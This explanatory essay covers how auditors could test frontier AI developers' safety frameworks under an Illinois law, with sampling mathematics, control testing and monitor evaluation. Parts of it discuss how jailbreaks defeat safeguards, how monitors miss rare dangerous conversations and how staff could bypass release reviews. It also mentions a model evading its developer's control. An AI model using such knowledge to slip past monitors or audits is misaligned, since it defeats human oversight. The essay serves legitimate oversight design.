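An auditor should not accept an engagement without suitable criteria. Under ISAE 3000, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A company may write its own, but criteria are presumed suitable only when they come from law or from a recognized expert body that follows a transparent process, and even then an auditor must watch for signs that they are unsuitable. The presumption reasonably covers the ten matters that the Illinois Act requires a framework to address, but it shouldn't cover the thresholds and procedures that the developer sets for them.

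Criteria are relevant if they lead to conclusions that help users make decisions, and understandable if users can follow those conclusions. Most frameworks could probably meet both requirements. For example, a rule that no model goes on sale until a committee has read the results of its biology evaluations is relevant to anyone worried about pathogens, and an official without technical training can follow it.

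Criteria are complete if they leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect users' decisions. The auditor can check a framework's completeness against the Act, which defines catastrophic risk by three kinds of model behavior. If a framework requires reviewers to consider weapons and cyberattacks but does not mention a model evading its developer's control, the auditor can report that gap without judging how likely a model is to do so.

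Reliability is more difficult. Criteria are reliable if different auditors in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results. The PCAOB applies the same idea to companies' statements about their own compliance, and gives "very effective" as an example of wording too subjective for an auditor to accept. "Adequate mitigations" has the same defect unless the framework explains how reviewers decide what is adequate. An audit firm could test the criteria's reliability before signing the contract by giving two of its teams the framework and one old release file, then comparing their answers.

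Neutral criteria are free from bias. A developer that writes its own thresholds can choose them after seeing early test results for the model it wants to sell. Suppose a model scores 38 percent on a virology test in March, and in April the developer sets the threshold for extra safeguards at 40 percent. The threshold may be sensible, but the auditor should ask for the drafts, their dates and the reasons for the choice.

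Users must also be able to see the criteria, but Section 10(g) of the Act lets a developer redact its framework. If the developer redacts the 40 percent threshold, the public can't interpret a finding that the developer complied with it. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor restricts a report to named users when only those users have access to the criteria. The Illinois developer must publish its report, so the two rules would conflict. The auditor's best option may be to list the conclusions that rest on redacted criteria.

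Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors should be able to set their own metrics and criteria instead of accepting the company's, and should protect them against gaming. Criteria set by auditors would be more neutral, but it would be unfair to report that a company breached a standard it first saw after the audited year had ended. An auditor could avoid this by judging compliance against the published framework and reporting separately on how that framework compares with the auditor's own criteria.

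A vague duty needs a specific interpretation before anyone can test compliance with it. Where a requirement needs interpretation, the PCAOB standard allows the auditor to add a paragraph to the report that sets out management's interpretation and its source. A developer might treat internal use as extensive once an unreleased model consumes more than 2 percent of the company's computing power in a month. Readers could then dispute the 2 percent threshold, which they would not see if the auditor reported only that the company had complied.

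Under the PCAOB standard, the company should also evaluate its own compliance and put its conclusion in writing. Regulators of stockbrokers already rely on this arrangement. Under PCAOB's *Attestation Standard No. 1*, the broker files a report asserting that it kept the required capital and that its controls worked, and the auditor gives an opinion on those assertions. Illinois does not explicitly require a developer to make a written assertion to its auditor. If the company refuses to make one, the auditor of a compulsory examination should, under the PCAOB standard, give no opinion unless the evidence supports an adverse one. If the company agrees, Section 10(f) forbids it from making materially false statements in the document about its compliance with the framework, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

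### The audit risk model

Auditors can't check everything, so they decide in advance how much risk of a wrong conclusion they will accept. Textbooks write this as

AR = IR × CR × DR

Audit risk (AR) is the risk that the auditor gives a clean opinion although the company has materially failed to comply. Inherent risk (IR) is the chance that a material failure would occur if the company had no controls. Control risk (CR) is the chance that the company's controls would neither prevent such a failure nor catch it in time. Detection risk (DR) is the chance that the auditor's own tests would miss the failure. The PCAOB defines these three components without setting figures, and many auditors grade each one as high, medium or low.

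Suppose an auditor of release reviews accepts an audit risk of 5 percent. The PCAOB lists several influences on inherent risk, including how complex the requirements are, how long the company has been subject to them and what experience the auditor has of its compliance. In the first year of the Illinois audits most of these will point to a high figure, say 80 percent. If the auditor doesn't test the company's controls, control risk has to be 100 percent. Then

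DR = 0.05 ÷ (0.80 × 1.00) = 0.0625

so the auditor's direct checks must catch almost 94 percent of material failures. If tests of the controls justify a control risk of 25 percent, detection risk can rise to 0.05 ÷ (0.80 × 0.25), which is 25 percent, and the auditor can do much less direct checking.

The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which audits American military contractors under the AICPA's attestation standards, limits how far its auditors can reduce their checks of records by relying on a contractor's controls. They may set control risk below the maximum only if they have tested the controls and found them effective for the whole period. Even then, they must examine some of the underlying records. Under the same rule, a developer that installed a good release gate in October could not use it to reduce the checks on releases from the spring.

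The 5 percent is the chance that a material failure exists and the auditor misses it, which is lower than the chance that a clean report is wrong. If 100 developers have inherent risk of 80 percent and no working controls, 80 have a material failure and the auditor misses five of them. With no false alarms, the auditor issues clean reports to those five and to the 20 developers without a failure, so 20 percent of clean reports are wrong. If control risk is 25 percent instead, only 20 developers have a failure that gets past their controls. The auditor again misses five but issues 85 clean reports, so about 6 percent are wrong. At the same audit risk, a clean report is therefore much more likely to be wrong when the developer's controls are poor.

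Multiplying the risks also assumes that they are unrelated, which is doubtful for a company racing a competitor. Suppose a developer is under such pressure in half its releases that inherent and control risk are both 90 percent, while in the other half both are 10 percent. Each averages 50 percent, so the formula gives a 25 percent chance of an uncorrected failure. The true figure is the average of 81 percent and 1 percent, or 41 percent. An auditor who planned for 5 percent audit risk would therefore face a risk of about 8 percent. Auditors can correct for this by assessing rushed releases separately and testing them more heavily.

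### Evidence, and whether a control worked

American auditing standards rank tests of a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, the tests are asking people about the control (inquiry), watching them carry it out (observation), inspecting the documents it leaves behind, and independently carrying it out again (reperformance). Written confirmation from someone outside the company is also strong evidence, because the company did not produce it.

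For a release review, inquiry means asking the committee's chair how the meeting went. DCAA auditors may not rely on inquiry alone, even to understand how a control is supposed to work. Observation means sitting in on a meeting, where members may be more careful than usual because an auditor is present. Inspection means reading the minutes and the risk assessment. To reperform the review, the auditor's specialists would apply the framework's rules to the same test results and compare their decision with the committee's. For confirmation, the auditor could ask an outside testing company when it delivered its findings and whether the copy in the developer's file is complete.

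Auditors judge a control's design separately from its operation. The design is deficient if a necessary control is missing, or if the control would not achieve its purpose even when everyone followed it. For example, a committee's design is deficient if it receives only a one-page summary from the product team. Operation is deficient if a well-designed control does not work as intended, or if the person responsible lacks the authority or skill to carry it out. Auditors assess design first because there is little point in testing forty meetings of a committee that could not have stopped a release.

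*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists release gates, safety committees, escalation and override controls among the governance arrangements that auditors could examine. The table applies the method to an imaginary framework with similar controls.

| Assertion | Control | Test | Evidence | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every frontier model released during the year had a review | The release system will not publish a model without a review number | List all releases from server records and match each to a review; try to publish a dummy model without a number | Server records, review files, result of the trial | A release with no review |
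| The review finished before the decision | The system locks the review before the decision form opens | Compare the two times recorded by the system | System logs, not dates typed on forms | A review completed after the decision |
| Reviewers had the current risk assessment | The system sends them the latest approved version | Compare the version sent with the version history | File identifiers and delivery records | An outdated or incomplete version |
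| The right people took part | The framework names the members and a quorum | Match attendance to the list; interview two members separately | Attendance records, appointment letters, interview notes | No quorum, or a deputy without authority to object |
| They reviewed whether the mitigations were adequate | Members must give reasons for each risk above a threshold | Reperform the decision from the same test results | Test results, written reasons, the specialists' own conclusion | A result above the threshold with no reasons, or reasons that contradict the results |
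| The review could affect the decision | The safety officer can block a release or attach conditions | Trace every objection and condition to what happened next | Minutes, messages, engineering tickets | A release that went ahead before the company met a condition |

If the auditor picks entries from the review log and looks for the matching releases, the test can show that the logged reviews concern real models, but it can't reveal a release that was never logged. To find one, the auditor has to start with records that the safety team doesn't control, such as server or billing records, and check that each release in them appears in the log.

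The fifth assertion is the hardest to test. The committee may have followed the rules even if the auditor's specialists would have decided differently. A deviation requires something more definite than disagreement, such as a reason that contradicts the test results or a threshold that nobody discussed.

### Materiality without a sum of money

Financial auditors usually start judging materiality with a numerical threshold, commonly 5 percent of profit before tax. For a company with a pre-tax profit of $200 million, the threshold would be $10 million, so an error of $3 million would probably not matter to investors by itself. No equivalent figure exists for a missed safety review. According to the PCAOB standard, compliance requirements may not be measurable in money, and auditors should consider the nature of the requirements, the nature and frequency of the failures, and the needs and expectations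 of the report's users. The standard does not explain how to weigh these factors against each other.

An auditor could measure a deviation by its severity (how much it could have raised the risk of a catastrophe), its rate (how often it happened) or its nature (whether it was accidental, deliberate or concealed). These measures give quite different results for a developer that releases nine models in a year.

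| Deviation | Severity | Rate | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives release the most capable model without a review | Possibly very high | 1 in 9 | Deliberate, by senior staff |
| The committee signs every form two days late | Very low | 9 in 9 | Careless routine |
| The committee reads an old risk assessment, but the new one agrees with it | None this time | 1 in 9 | Accidental, from a weak control |
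| A manager backdates the form for a minor model | Very low | 1 in 9 | Dishonest |

The public cares most about severity, but it is the hardest to estimate. To call the missing review severe, the auditor needs some idea of what the review would have found, and the developer can reply that the model turned out to be harmless. An auditor can avoid some of this argument by judging the severity that was possible when the developer made its decision. If nobody had yet assessed whether the model could help to make a pathogen, the possible severity was high, whatever later tests found.

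Rate is objective and easy to compare between years. But an auditor who used it alone would treat the late signatures as nine times as serious as the missing review. The rate also depends on what counts as a release. One missed review among nine releases is 11 percent, but a company that counts 200 small updates as separate releases can report 0.5 percent for the same lapse.

The nature of a failure is the best guide to whether the auditor can trust the rest of the evidence. The backdated form added almost no danger by itself, but the auditor now has to doubt every other date the manager supplied. The PCAOB standard warns that procedures good at finding accidental failures may miss deliberate ones that several people work together to hide.

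A workable rule would combine the three. An auditor could treat a single deviation as material if someone bypassed or falsified a review, or if it involved a model that had or might have crossed one of the framework's danger thresholds. For the remaining deviations, which are mostly clerical, the auditor could set a maximum rate. The auditor should write these rules down before opening the files, because it is tempting to find a reason to call a failure immaterial when dealing with the client. The materiality thresholds should be strict, since the audit report's users include people who might be harmed. DCAA's manual similarly allows lower materiality levels for government work because of that work's visibility and sensitivity.

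Accountants' forms of opinion also help auditors decide whether a developer with a material deviation can still have "substantially complied". An unqualified opinion means that the auditor found no material failure. A qualified opinion means that the company materially complied except in a stated respect. An adverse opinion means that the failures were so serious or widespread that reporting them as an exception would mislead, and a disclaimer means that the auditor could not get enough evidence to form a view. By analogy, a developer with one contained material deviation could have substantially complied, subject to a prominent exception, but one whose executives routinely overruled the safety officer could not.

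### The Compliance Supplement as a model

The US government already publishes a manual that turns legal duties into things an auditor can test. States, cities, universities and charities that spend large amounts of federal grant money need an annual audit of whether they followed the grants' conditions. The White House's budget office issues the manual for these audits, called the Compliance Supplement, each year. A table in it shows which types of requirement auditors should test for each grant program. Another part describes each type, with audit objectives and suggested procedures.

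For example, recipients must not do certain kinds of business with companies the government has barred. The audit objective is to determine whether the recipient checked if companies were barred. The auditor can sample contracts and look for evidence of the check, such as a search of the federal list of excluded companies or a signed certificate from the supplier. An auditor can do this competently with little knowledge of highways or school lunches.

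The suggested procedures in the White House's *Compliance Requirements* (2024) use "should", which marks a recommended approach, rather than "must", which marks what an auditor has to do. Auditors must decide for themselves whether the suggested procedures are enough to meet the objective. The White House's *Background, Purpose, and Applicability* (2024) also tells them to ask management and read the grant documents to see whether the manual's listed requirements are current and whether others apply. The 1998 edition of *Compliance Requirements* allowed auditors to skip a requirement only if it did not apply to the recipient or if breaking it could not have a material effect on the program.

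An Illinois supplement could treat "use it extensively internally" the same way. The objective would be to determine whether the developer reviewed each unreleased frontier model before using it extensively. Under the suggested procedures, the auditor might obtain computing records for all unreleased models, rank the models by how much work they did, and look for a dated review of each model near the top. The supplement could also include a default threshold for "extensively", revised every year.

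The federal rules behind the Supplement, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), do not apply to for-profit organizations, so Illinois would have to write its own version. States can do this. The Florida Department of Financial Services has a manual for state-funded projects with the same combination of a table of requirements, audit objectives and suggested procedures. But federal officials write the conditions of a grant before the recipient spends the money, and many recipients share the same conditions, whereas each AI developer writes its own framework. A common supplement could cover the duties in the Act, but each auditor would need an extra chapter on the promises of the company being audited.

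Illinois's agency has no explicit power to make such a manual binding, though an auditor could agree to use one. Under PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, an accountant who works for the benefit of a government body and agrees to follow its procedures must follow them. The profession could also write the manual itself. The AICPA (2019) explains that its guides for specialized industries are recommendations, but an auditor who departs from one should document how else the work met the underlying standard. A guide to auditing AI developers would therefore have some force without new legislation.

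### Audit records and the limits on note-taking

Auditors must record their work in working papers. DCAA, following federal auditing standards, requires enough detail for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and from where, and what it concluded. The papers record which specific items were tested, who tested them and when, and how the team dealt with information that contradicted its conclusion. A supervisor must review the evidence before the report goes out.

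The Illinois Act allows a developer to restrict note-taking and copying, and developers have serious reasons to do so. A document that explains how a model's safeguards failed could help an attacker, and an audit firm's computers may be less secure than the developer's. But an auditor who reads a risk assessment and can't keep notes or copies has no way to show a supervisor, a regulator or next year's auditor what it contained, and must rely on memory if the developer later disputes a finding.

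The Act gives some support for a narrow reading of these restrictions. It requires the audit to be consistent with generally accepted auditing standards, and every serious candidate for those standards requires documentation. Section 15(f)(4) also exempts an auditor's "work papers, notes, or derivative documents" that reach the state from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislature evidently expected auditors to have notes. A reasonable conclusion is that a developer may control where the notes stay and what they contain, but may not prevent the auditor from keeping an adequate record.

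If a developer goes further, auditing standards provide a response. The PCAOB's stockbroker standard requires auditors to modify their report when the scope of the examination is restricted. DCAA auditors who can't get the records they need must disclose which auditing requirement they did not follow, why, and how this affected the results. Under GAO's *Stating Compliance with GAGAS in the Audit Report*, part of the federal auditing standards, they should consider how pervasive the problem was, whether it weakened the evidence and whether readers might misunderstand. An Illinois auditor could use the same approach and disclaim an opinion on the release reviews if the restrictions were severe enough. Because the developer must publish the report, it would have a reason to relax the restrictions.

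Less drastic arrangements could satisfy both sides. The auditor's detailed papers could stay at the developer's office, in a safe or on an encrypted computer to which only the auditor has the key. The supervisor would have to travel there to review them. The auditor could keep a list of file names, dates and cryptographic hashes outside the building. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, which almost certainly changes if the file does. The hash of an ordinary long report discloses practically nothing about it, but would let the auditor prove years later whether a document produced by the developer was the same one. This works only if the developer keeps the original. The Act requires it to keep the unredacted audit report, but doesn't clearly require it to keep all the evidence behind the report.

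Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of the audit team, on site, and using AI to summarize or analyze material that the company can't share directly. The team can still keep good records when only a few people have access, if one of them is senior enough to review the work. An AI summary is weaker evidence, because the auditor would also need to test whether the AI system had left anything out.

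### What carries over from financial auditing

Of the methods used in financial auditing, tests of controls transfer best to audits of foundation model safety. An auditor can check a release committee's membership, timing and documents much as they would check those of a bank's credit committee. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of governance as the cheapest type they compare and the slowest to go out of date. They rate audits of the models themselves as the most expensive and the quickest to lose value, because models and the techniques for defeating their safeguards keep changing.

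Financial auditors also depend on duplicate records. Every sale appears in at least two accounts, and customers, banks and suppliers hold matching records, so a false entry tends to leave a discrepancy. Safety records lack this redundancy, so a test that nobody wrote down may leave no trace elsewhere. Developers could create some redundancy by having their computing systems log every evaluation automatically. An auditor could then look for tests that used a day of computing time but produced no report.

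The annual timetable suits foundation models less well. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor checks events after the period ends for new information about compliance during the period, but does not have to look for later failures. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model is released roughly every 110 days. A report on 2028 that appears in April 2029 could therefore omit the company's newest model. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

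The nearest financial equivalent to auditing adequacy is auditing an estimate, such as a bank's expected loan losses. The auditor can test how the bank made the estimate, calculate an independent one, or wait to see what borrowers repay before signing the report. An auditor of an AI developer can copy the first approach by examining the release review and the second by having specialists repeat a dangerous-capability test. Waiting for outcomes is of little use for catastrophes. Banks can correct their estimates using long records of loan defaults, but a developer whose safeguards have never faced a determined attacker could have no recorded incidents and still be badly wrong about the risk.

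## How many records an auditor must examine

An AI developer that changes its safeguards 400 times a year should have 400 records, each showing who approved the change. An auditor checking whether every change had a safety review may not have time to read them all. The FRC, the UK's audit regulator, explains in *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* that testing every item is often impractical, so auditors examine some items and draw a conclusion about the whole set, called the population.

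Auditors usually use attribute sampling for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a change was reviewed. They pick records at random, count the deviations and calculate an upper limit for the deviation rate in the population. The main danger is sampling risk, which PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines as the possibility that testing a sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion than testing every record would.

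### Deriving the sample size

Let p be the fraction of records in a large population that contain a deviation. A record picked at random is clean with probability 1 − p, so n records are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a deviation rate of 5 percent, a sample of ten is entirely clean about 60 percent of the time, so ten clean records are weak evidence that the rate is lower than that. The auditor needs a sample large enough that it would rarely be clean if the rate were p or higher. If "rarely" means at most 5 percent of the time, then

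(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 5 percent, this is 2.996 ÷ 0.0513, or 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 clean records. When p is small, the number of records needed is close to 3 ÷ p, so ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many records.

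Auditors call this 95 percent confidence. It means that if the true rate were 5 percent or more, at most one audit in twenty would produce a clean sample. It doesn't mean there is a 95 percent probability that this developer's rate is below 5 percent, because that probability also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand.

An auditor can plan to tolerate one deviation. The sample then passes if it contains either none or one, so the condition becomes

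(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

For a rate of 5 percent, the smallest sample that satisfies it is 93.

| Rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Deviations allowed | Records needed by the formula | AICPA table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| 5% | 0 | 59 | 59 |
| 5% | 1 | 93 | 93 |
| 2% | 0 | 149 | 149 |
| 1% | 0 | 299 | No entry |
| One in a million | 0 | About 3 million | No entry |

The last column comes from Derks (2024), who reproduced the AICPA's 2017 tables to check audit software against them. Derks disputes a few of the printed entries, but none of these. The tables stop at 2 percent, which suggests that accountants rarely need to rule out anything lower. A companion table in McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* converts results into upper limits. With no deviations, the upper limit is 4.9 percent for 60 records and 1.0 percent for 300.

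The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) sets a minimum of 58 records for compliance tests at 95 percent confidence, one fewer than the formula gives. If the organization's compliance controls are effective, the auditor may accept 80 percent confidence and test only 32.

The auditor should write down how many deviations to allow, like the materiality rules, before opening the files. Suppose an auditor plans for 59 clean records, finds one deviation, and then tests another 34 to reach 93, the sample size that would have allowed one deviation from the start. A developer with a true deviation rate of 5 percent now has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from about 5 to 7.5 percent. GAO tells auditors that expanding a sample is generally inappropriate unless they planned for it in advance.

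An auditor who finds one unreviewed change in a sample of 93 can conclude that the overall rate of unreviewed changes is probably below 5 percent, but must still consider whether that change was material. HUD, the US housing department, tells auditors of its programs that a single exception indicates noncompliance, and that materiality determines how to report it.

### Three populations at one developer

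In one year, a hypothetical developer releases 12 models, makes 400 changes to its safeguards and monitors 2 billion conversations between users and its models. The auditor needs a different approach for the releases, the changes and the conversations.

The 12 releases are too few for the formula, which assumes that removing one record hardly changes the failure rate among the rest. If one release was not reviewed and the auditor tests five, the chance of missing it is 7 in 12, or 58 percent. Testing 11 still leaves an 8 percent chance, so only testing all 12 meets the 5 percent standard. Financial auditors often test far fewer. A practitioner's table in Audit Assistant's *What is an appropriate way to select a sample for compliance testing?* suggests two to four items for a monthly control, which would miss a single failure at least two-thirds of the time. That may be acceptable for a monthly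 bank reconciliation, where the next one will probably expose the error. But one unreviewed release could be the year's most dangerous model, and reading 12 files isn't much work.

Ordinary sampling works well for checking that the 400 changes were generally reviewed, but poorly for finding one serious breach. The formula gives 59 records for a rate of 5 percent, and a correction for the small population reduces this to 55. If all 55 records show a review, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 20 of the 400 changes lacked one. However, if an engineer bypassed the review once, to switch off a filter for questions about pathogens, a sample of 55 would miss that change 86 percent of the time.

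If an auditor samples 299 of the 2 billion conversations at random and finds that the monitor assigned a risk score to every one, the auditor can conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of all the conversations lack a score. A sample of that size would be almost useless for finding out whether a model gave expert help with a biological weapon, because almost 20 million conversations could contain such help even if the auditor found none. Finding none in a sample of three million would lower the limit to one in a million, but almost 2,000 such conversations could still exist, and reading the sample at a minute per conversation would take 25 people a year. To rule out even a single one with the same confidence, the auditor would have to read 1.9 billion conversations.

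Public auditors normally tolerate much higher rates than these. The US housing department's inspector general accepts an exception rate of 5 to 10 percent when planning a sample (HUD OIG, 2011). That is reasonable for loan files, but no regulator would accept a model helping users with weapons at that rate.

### What breaks the formula

The formula covers only the records on the auditor's list. Suppose the developer's log shows 380 changes, all reviewed. Engineers made 20 more changes directly on the servers during emergencies, without review. The true deviation rate is 5 percent, but an auditor could read all 380 entries and find nothing wrong. GAO therefore requires auditors to test whether a population is complete before they sample from it.

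A second list can help to estimate how much is missing. If server records show 300 changes and 285 of them are also in the log, the log contains 95 percent of the changes that the servers recorded. If it contains the same share of all changes, the total is

380 × 300 ÷ 285 = 400

The auditor can identify 15 of the missing changes from the server records and should suspect that about five more are on neither list. This estimate is reliable only if changes missing from one list are no more likely than others to be missing from the second. Someone hiding a change would probably remove it from both, making the estimate too low.

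Records on the list can also go missing. If the auditor selects a change and the developer can't find the approval, under GAO's rule the auditor looks for other evidence and, if there is none, counts the record as a deviation. If missing records weren't counted, a developer could improve its results by losing files.

Sampling records in groups causes problems when the records are not independent. If engineers submit changes in batches of ten and a manager approves each batch with one signature, an auditor who picks six batches at random and reads all 60 records has tested only six approvals. Six clean results rule out only failure rates above 39 percent. Picking 60 individual changes at random from the full list avoids this problem, because the selections are independent even if the approvals are not.

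Dependence is harder to avoid in tests of AI agents, where the auditor wants to know about future attempts and has no complete list to sample from. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what an agent's repeated failures can prove about a dangerous task with several steps. In one example, testers test an agent ten times on each of four steps, and it fails every time. If a failure in real use would send the agent back to the beginning, this record shows with 97.5 percent confidence that its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1 percent. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that claim for only ten attempts.

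Even these results hold only if the agent's chance of success at each step stays below a limit, whatever happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that a limit that holds only on average can mislead an auditor. Suppose every attempt succeeds in the 1 percent of campaigns where some hidden condition is present, and fails in the rest. An auditor who treated two steps as independent would put the chance of completing both at 1 in 10,000, when it is 1 in 100. The calculation also assumes that an agent placed at step three by testers is at least as likely to succeed as one that got there by itself, and the tests don't check this.

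Controls may change during the year. If the developer replaced its approval software on October 1, a sample of 59 spread evenly over the year would include about 15 changes made under the new system. If all 15 records were clean, the auditor could rule out only failure rates above about 18 percent for that system. GAO advises auditors to consider whether different locations share one system of control and to sample each separately if they don't. The same reasoning applies to periods before and after a major change.

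Model outputs add a complication because the same prompt can produce different answers. If a prompt leads to a dangerous answer in 2 percent of runs, an auditor who tries it once will miss the problem 98 percent of the time, and one who tries it ten times will miss it 82 percent of the time. Running 59 prompts ten times each is not equivalent to 590 independent tests, because the repeats give better information about those 59 prompts but none about the prompts the auditor didn't choose.

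The formula fails most seriously when there are adversaries, because they don't choose prompts at random. Suppose one prompt in 10 million gets past a model's safeguards. A random test of 3 million prompts would find no failures about 74 percent of the time. An attacker who discovered such a prompt could use it every day and post it online, so the failure rate in use could be far higher than the rate in testing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) and adds that less deliberate differences between training and use can have a similar effect. A developer could also be an adversary, if its staff learned which records the auditor would select and tidied them first. Auditors should therefore make the random selection themselves and reveal it as late as possible.

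### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Aviation engineers had to verify very small failure rates long before AI developers did. Two 1993 papers argued that ordinary testing could not show that critical software was as reliable as regulators required. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that could have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see a failure, and those testing 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years.

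Butler and Finelli then considered two possible ways around this. The first was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. Using data from a real program, they calculated that finding the last bug engineers would need to remove would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Engineers could instead have separate teams write three versions of the program and take the majority output. If each version failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that they failed together much more often than independence would predict.

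The second argument matters for AI developers that rely on several safeguards at once. Suppose a model's training, a filter and an account monitor each miss one dangerous request in a thousand. Only one in a billion would get past all three if the safeguards failed independently. But a request disguised as a student's homework might get past all three for the same reason, so the combined rate could be close to one in a thousand. An auditor shouldn't accept the one-in-a-billion figure without tests of the safeguards working together.

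Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated how much an observer should learn from a period without failures. If the observer starts with no useful knowledge and the software runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only about a 0.1 percent chance of reaching a million. Stronger conclusions require strong evidence from elsewhere, such as a good record with similar products, but Littlewood and Strigini found that such a record doesn't help much either. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer again starts with no useful knowledge, its probability of succeeding next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). By this reasoning, after a developer's first ten releases had all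 been safe, the next would still have a 1 in 12 chance of being unsafe. Combining the two kinds of evidence justifies more confidence than either alone, but still less than is required.

These arguments do not set the same limit for every system. Butler and Finelli accepted that engineers could measure extreme reliability in a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. For example, if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the necessary testing takes about 16 months. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) likewise argued that the measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all of them. In a follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied ever proposing a fixed numerical limit. They wrote that cheaper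 computers had made much longer tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the means of judging answers right or wrong had become more important.

Language models fit this later description because a developer can run many copies at once. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models with up to a million runs on variations of simple math problems. Where a model made no mistakes, the paper gave an upper limit of 5.3 errors per million. The formula above gives the same limit at 99.5 percent confidence, and about 3 per million at 95 percent. A computer can mark a math problem instantly, but a biologist may need an hour to decide whether an answer would help someone make a pathogen, and two biologists may disagree.

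### Targeted selection, whole-population tests and planted faults

Auditors can improve their chances of finding failures by looking where failures are likely. In the sample of 400 changes, an auditor might first read all 30 that affected the biology filter and then draw a random sample from the other 370. The auditor would then find the change made by the engineer who switched off the filter, if it was in the log. But results from the 30 changes apply only to those 30. GAO likewise distinguishes random samples, which support a conclusion about the population, from items chosen by judgment, which support one only about the items tested.

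Researchers have found ways to target likely failures in language models and still estimate the overall failure rate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have a model begin many answers, then devote more computing to those that its internal activity suggests are heading toward a failure. They weight each answer to correct for this focus on likely failures. They found this method more efficient and reliable than plain random sampling on safety-related tasks.

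An auditor would need access to the model's internals to use this method, and the Illinois Act doesn't clearly grant that access. The estimate also applies only to the kind of prompts the testers started with, so adversaries remain a problem. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* used a related technique and found that the technique saved the most effort when failures were concentrated in a few kinds of input.

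Software can sometimes remove the need to sample. A short program could compare the approval time with the deployment time for all 400 changes and list every change that went live before it was approved. Wolters Kluwer's *Sampling theory* argues that small samples of a control often mislead auditors, because large organizations that appear well controlled still have exceptions. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it sells audit software, but the conclusion is surely right for simple checks on complete digital records. Developers keep most of their records digitally, and an auditor who can check all of them has no good reason to sample.

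Testing every record eliminates sampling risk but not what the PCAOB calls nonsampling risk, which includes the risk that the auditor applies the wrong test or misreads the result. For example, a program that checks whether each change was approved will miss a manager who approved 40 changes in four minutes without reading them, unless someone also programmed it to flag rapid approvals.

The limits of whole-population testing are clearer with the 2 billion conversations. Suppose 200 of them contain dangerous help, and the developer runs a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) over all 2 billion. It catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. Reviewers would receive 180 real cases among about 2 million false alarms. The classifier would pass the other 20 as harmless, and a random sample of 3 million of the conversations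 it passed would have only about a 3 percent chance of including any of them.

When real faults are scarce, auditors can plant their own, for which they already know the right answers. An auditor could send 59 invented dangerous conversations through the monitor and, if it caught them all, conclude with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 5 percent of conversations like those. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 conversations, again with none missed.

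Planted faults can also help auditors estimate how many real ones the monitor missed. For example, a monitor might catch 80 of 100 planted conversations and 40 real ones over the same period. If real ones are equally easy to catch, those 40 are about 80 percent of the total, so there were about 50 real ones and the monitor missed about ten.

The weak point is the assumption that planted and real faults are equally easy to catch. Auditors will tend to plant attacks they know, and the developer has probably trained its monitor on the same ones. Outside specialists would make the test harder and more informative by inventing new attacks, although a skilled attacker might still try something none of them had considered.

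Planting faults is less useful for testing fixed software controls, since a release system that blocks one dummy model without a review number will presumably block the next 58 too. The auditor learns more by trying each route to publication once, including the emergency override. Someone senior at the developer must cooperate with either kind of test, so that a planted conversation isn't reported to the police. The people who run the monitor should not know when the test will happen, because they would probably be more careful that week.

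## Methods from safety engineering: safety cases and independent assessment

A sample of records can show that a committee reviewed every release, but not that the safeguards it approved were good enough. Engineers who build reactors and railways have a similar problem. They can't judge safety by counting accidents, because the ones they most want to prevent are too rare. While a compliance auditor asks whether the company followed a rule, a safety engineer asks what could go wrong, how likely and severe it would be, and whether the risk remaining after precautions is acceptable.

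*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university textbook chapter, uses the standard definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Testing cannot determine how much risk is unacceptable, so authorities, companies or society have to decide. A finding of adequacy depends on that decision, which the Illinois Act leaves to the developer.

### Claims, argument and evidence

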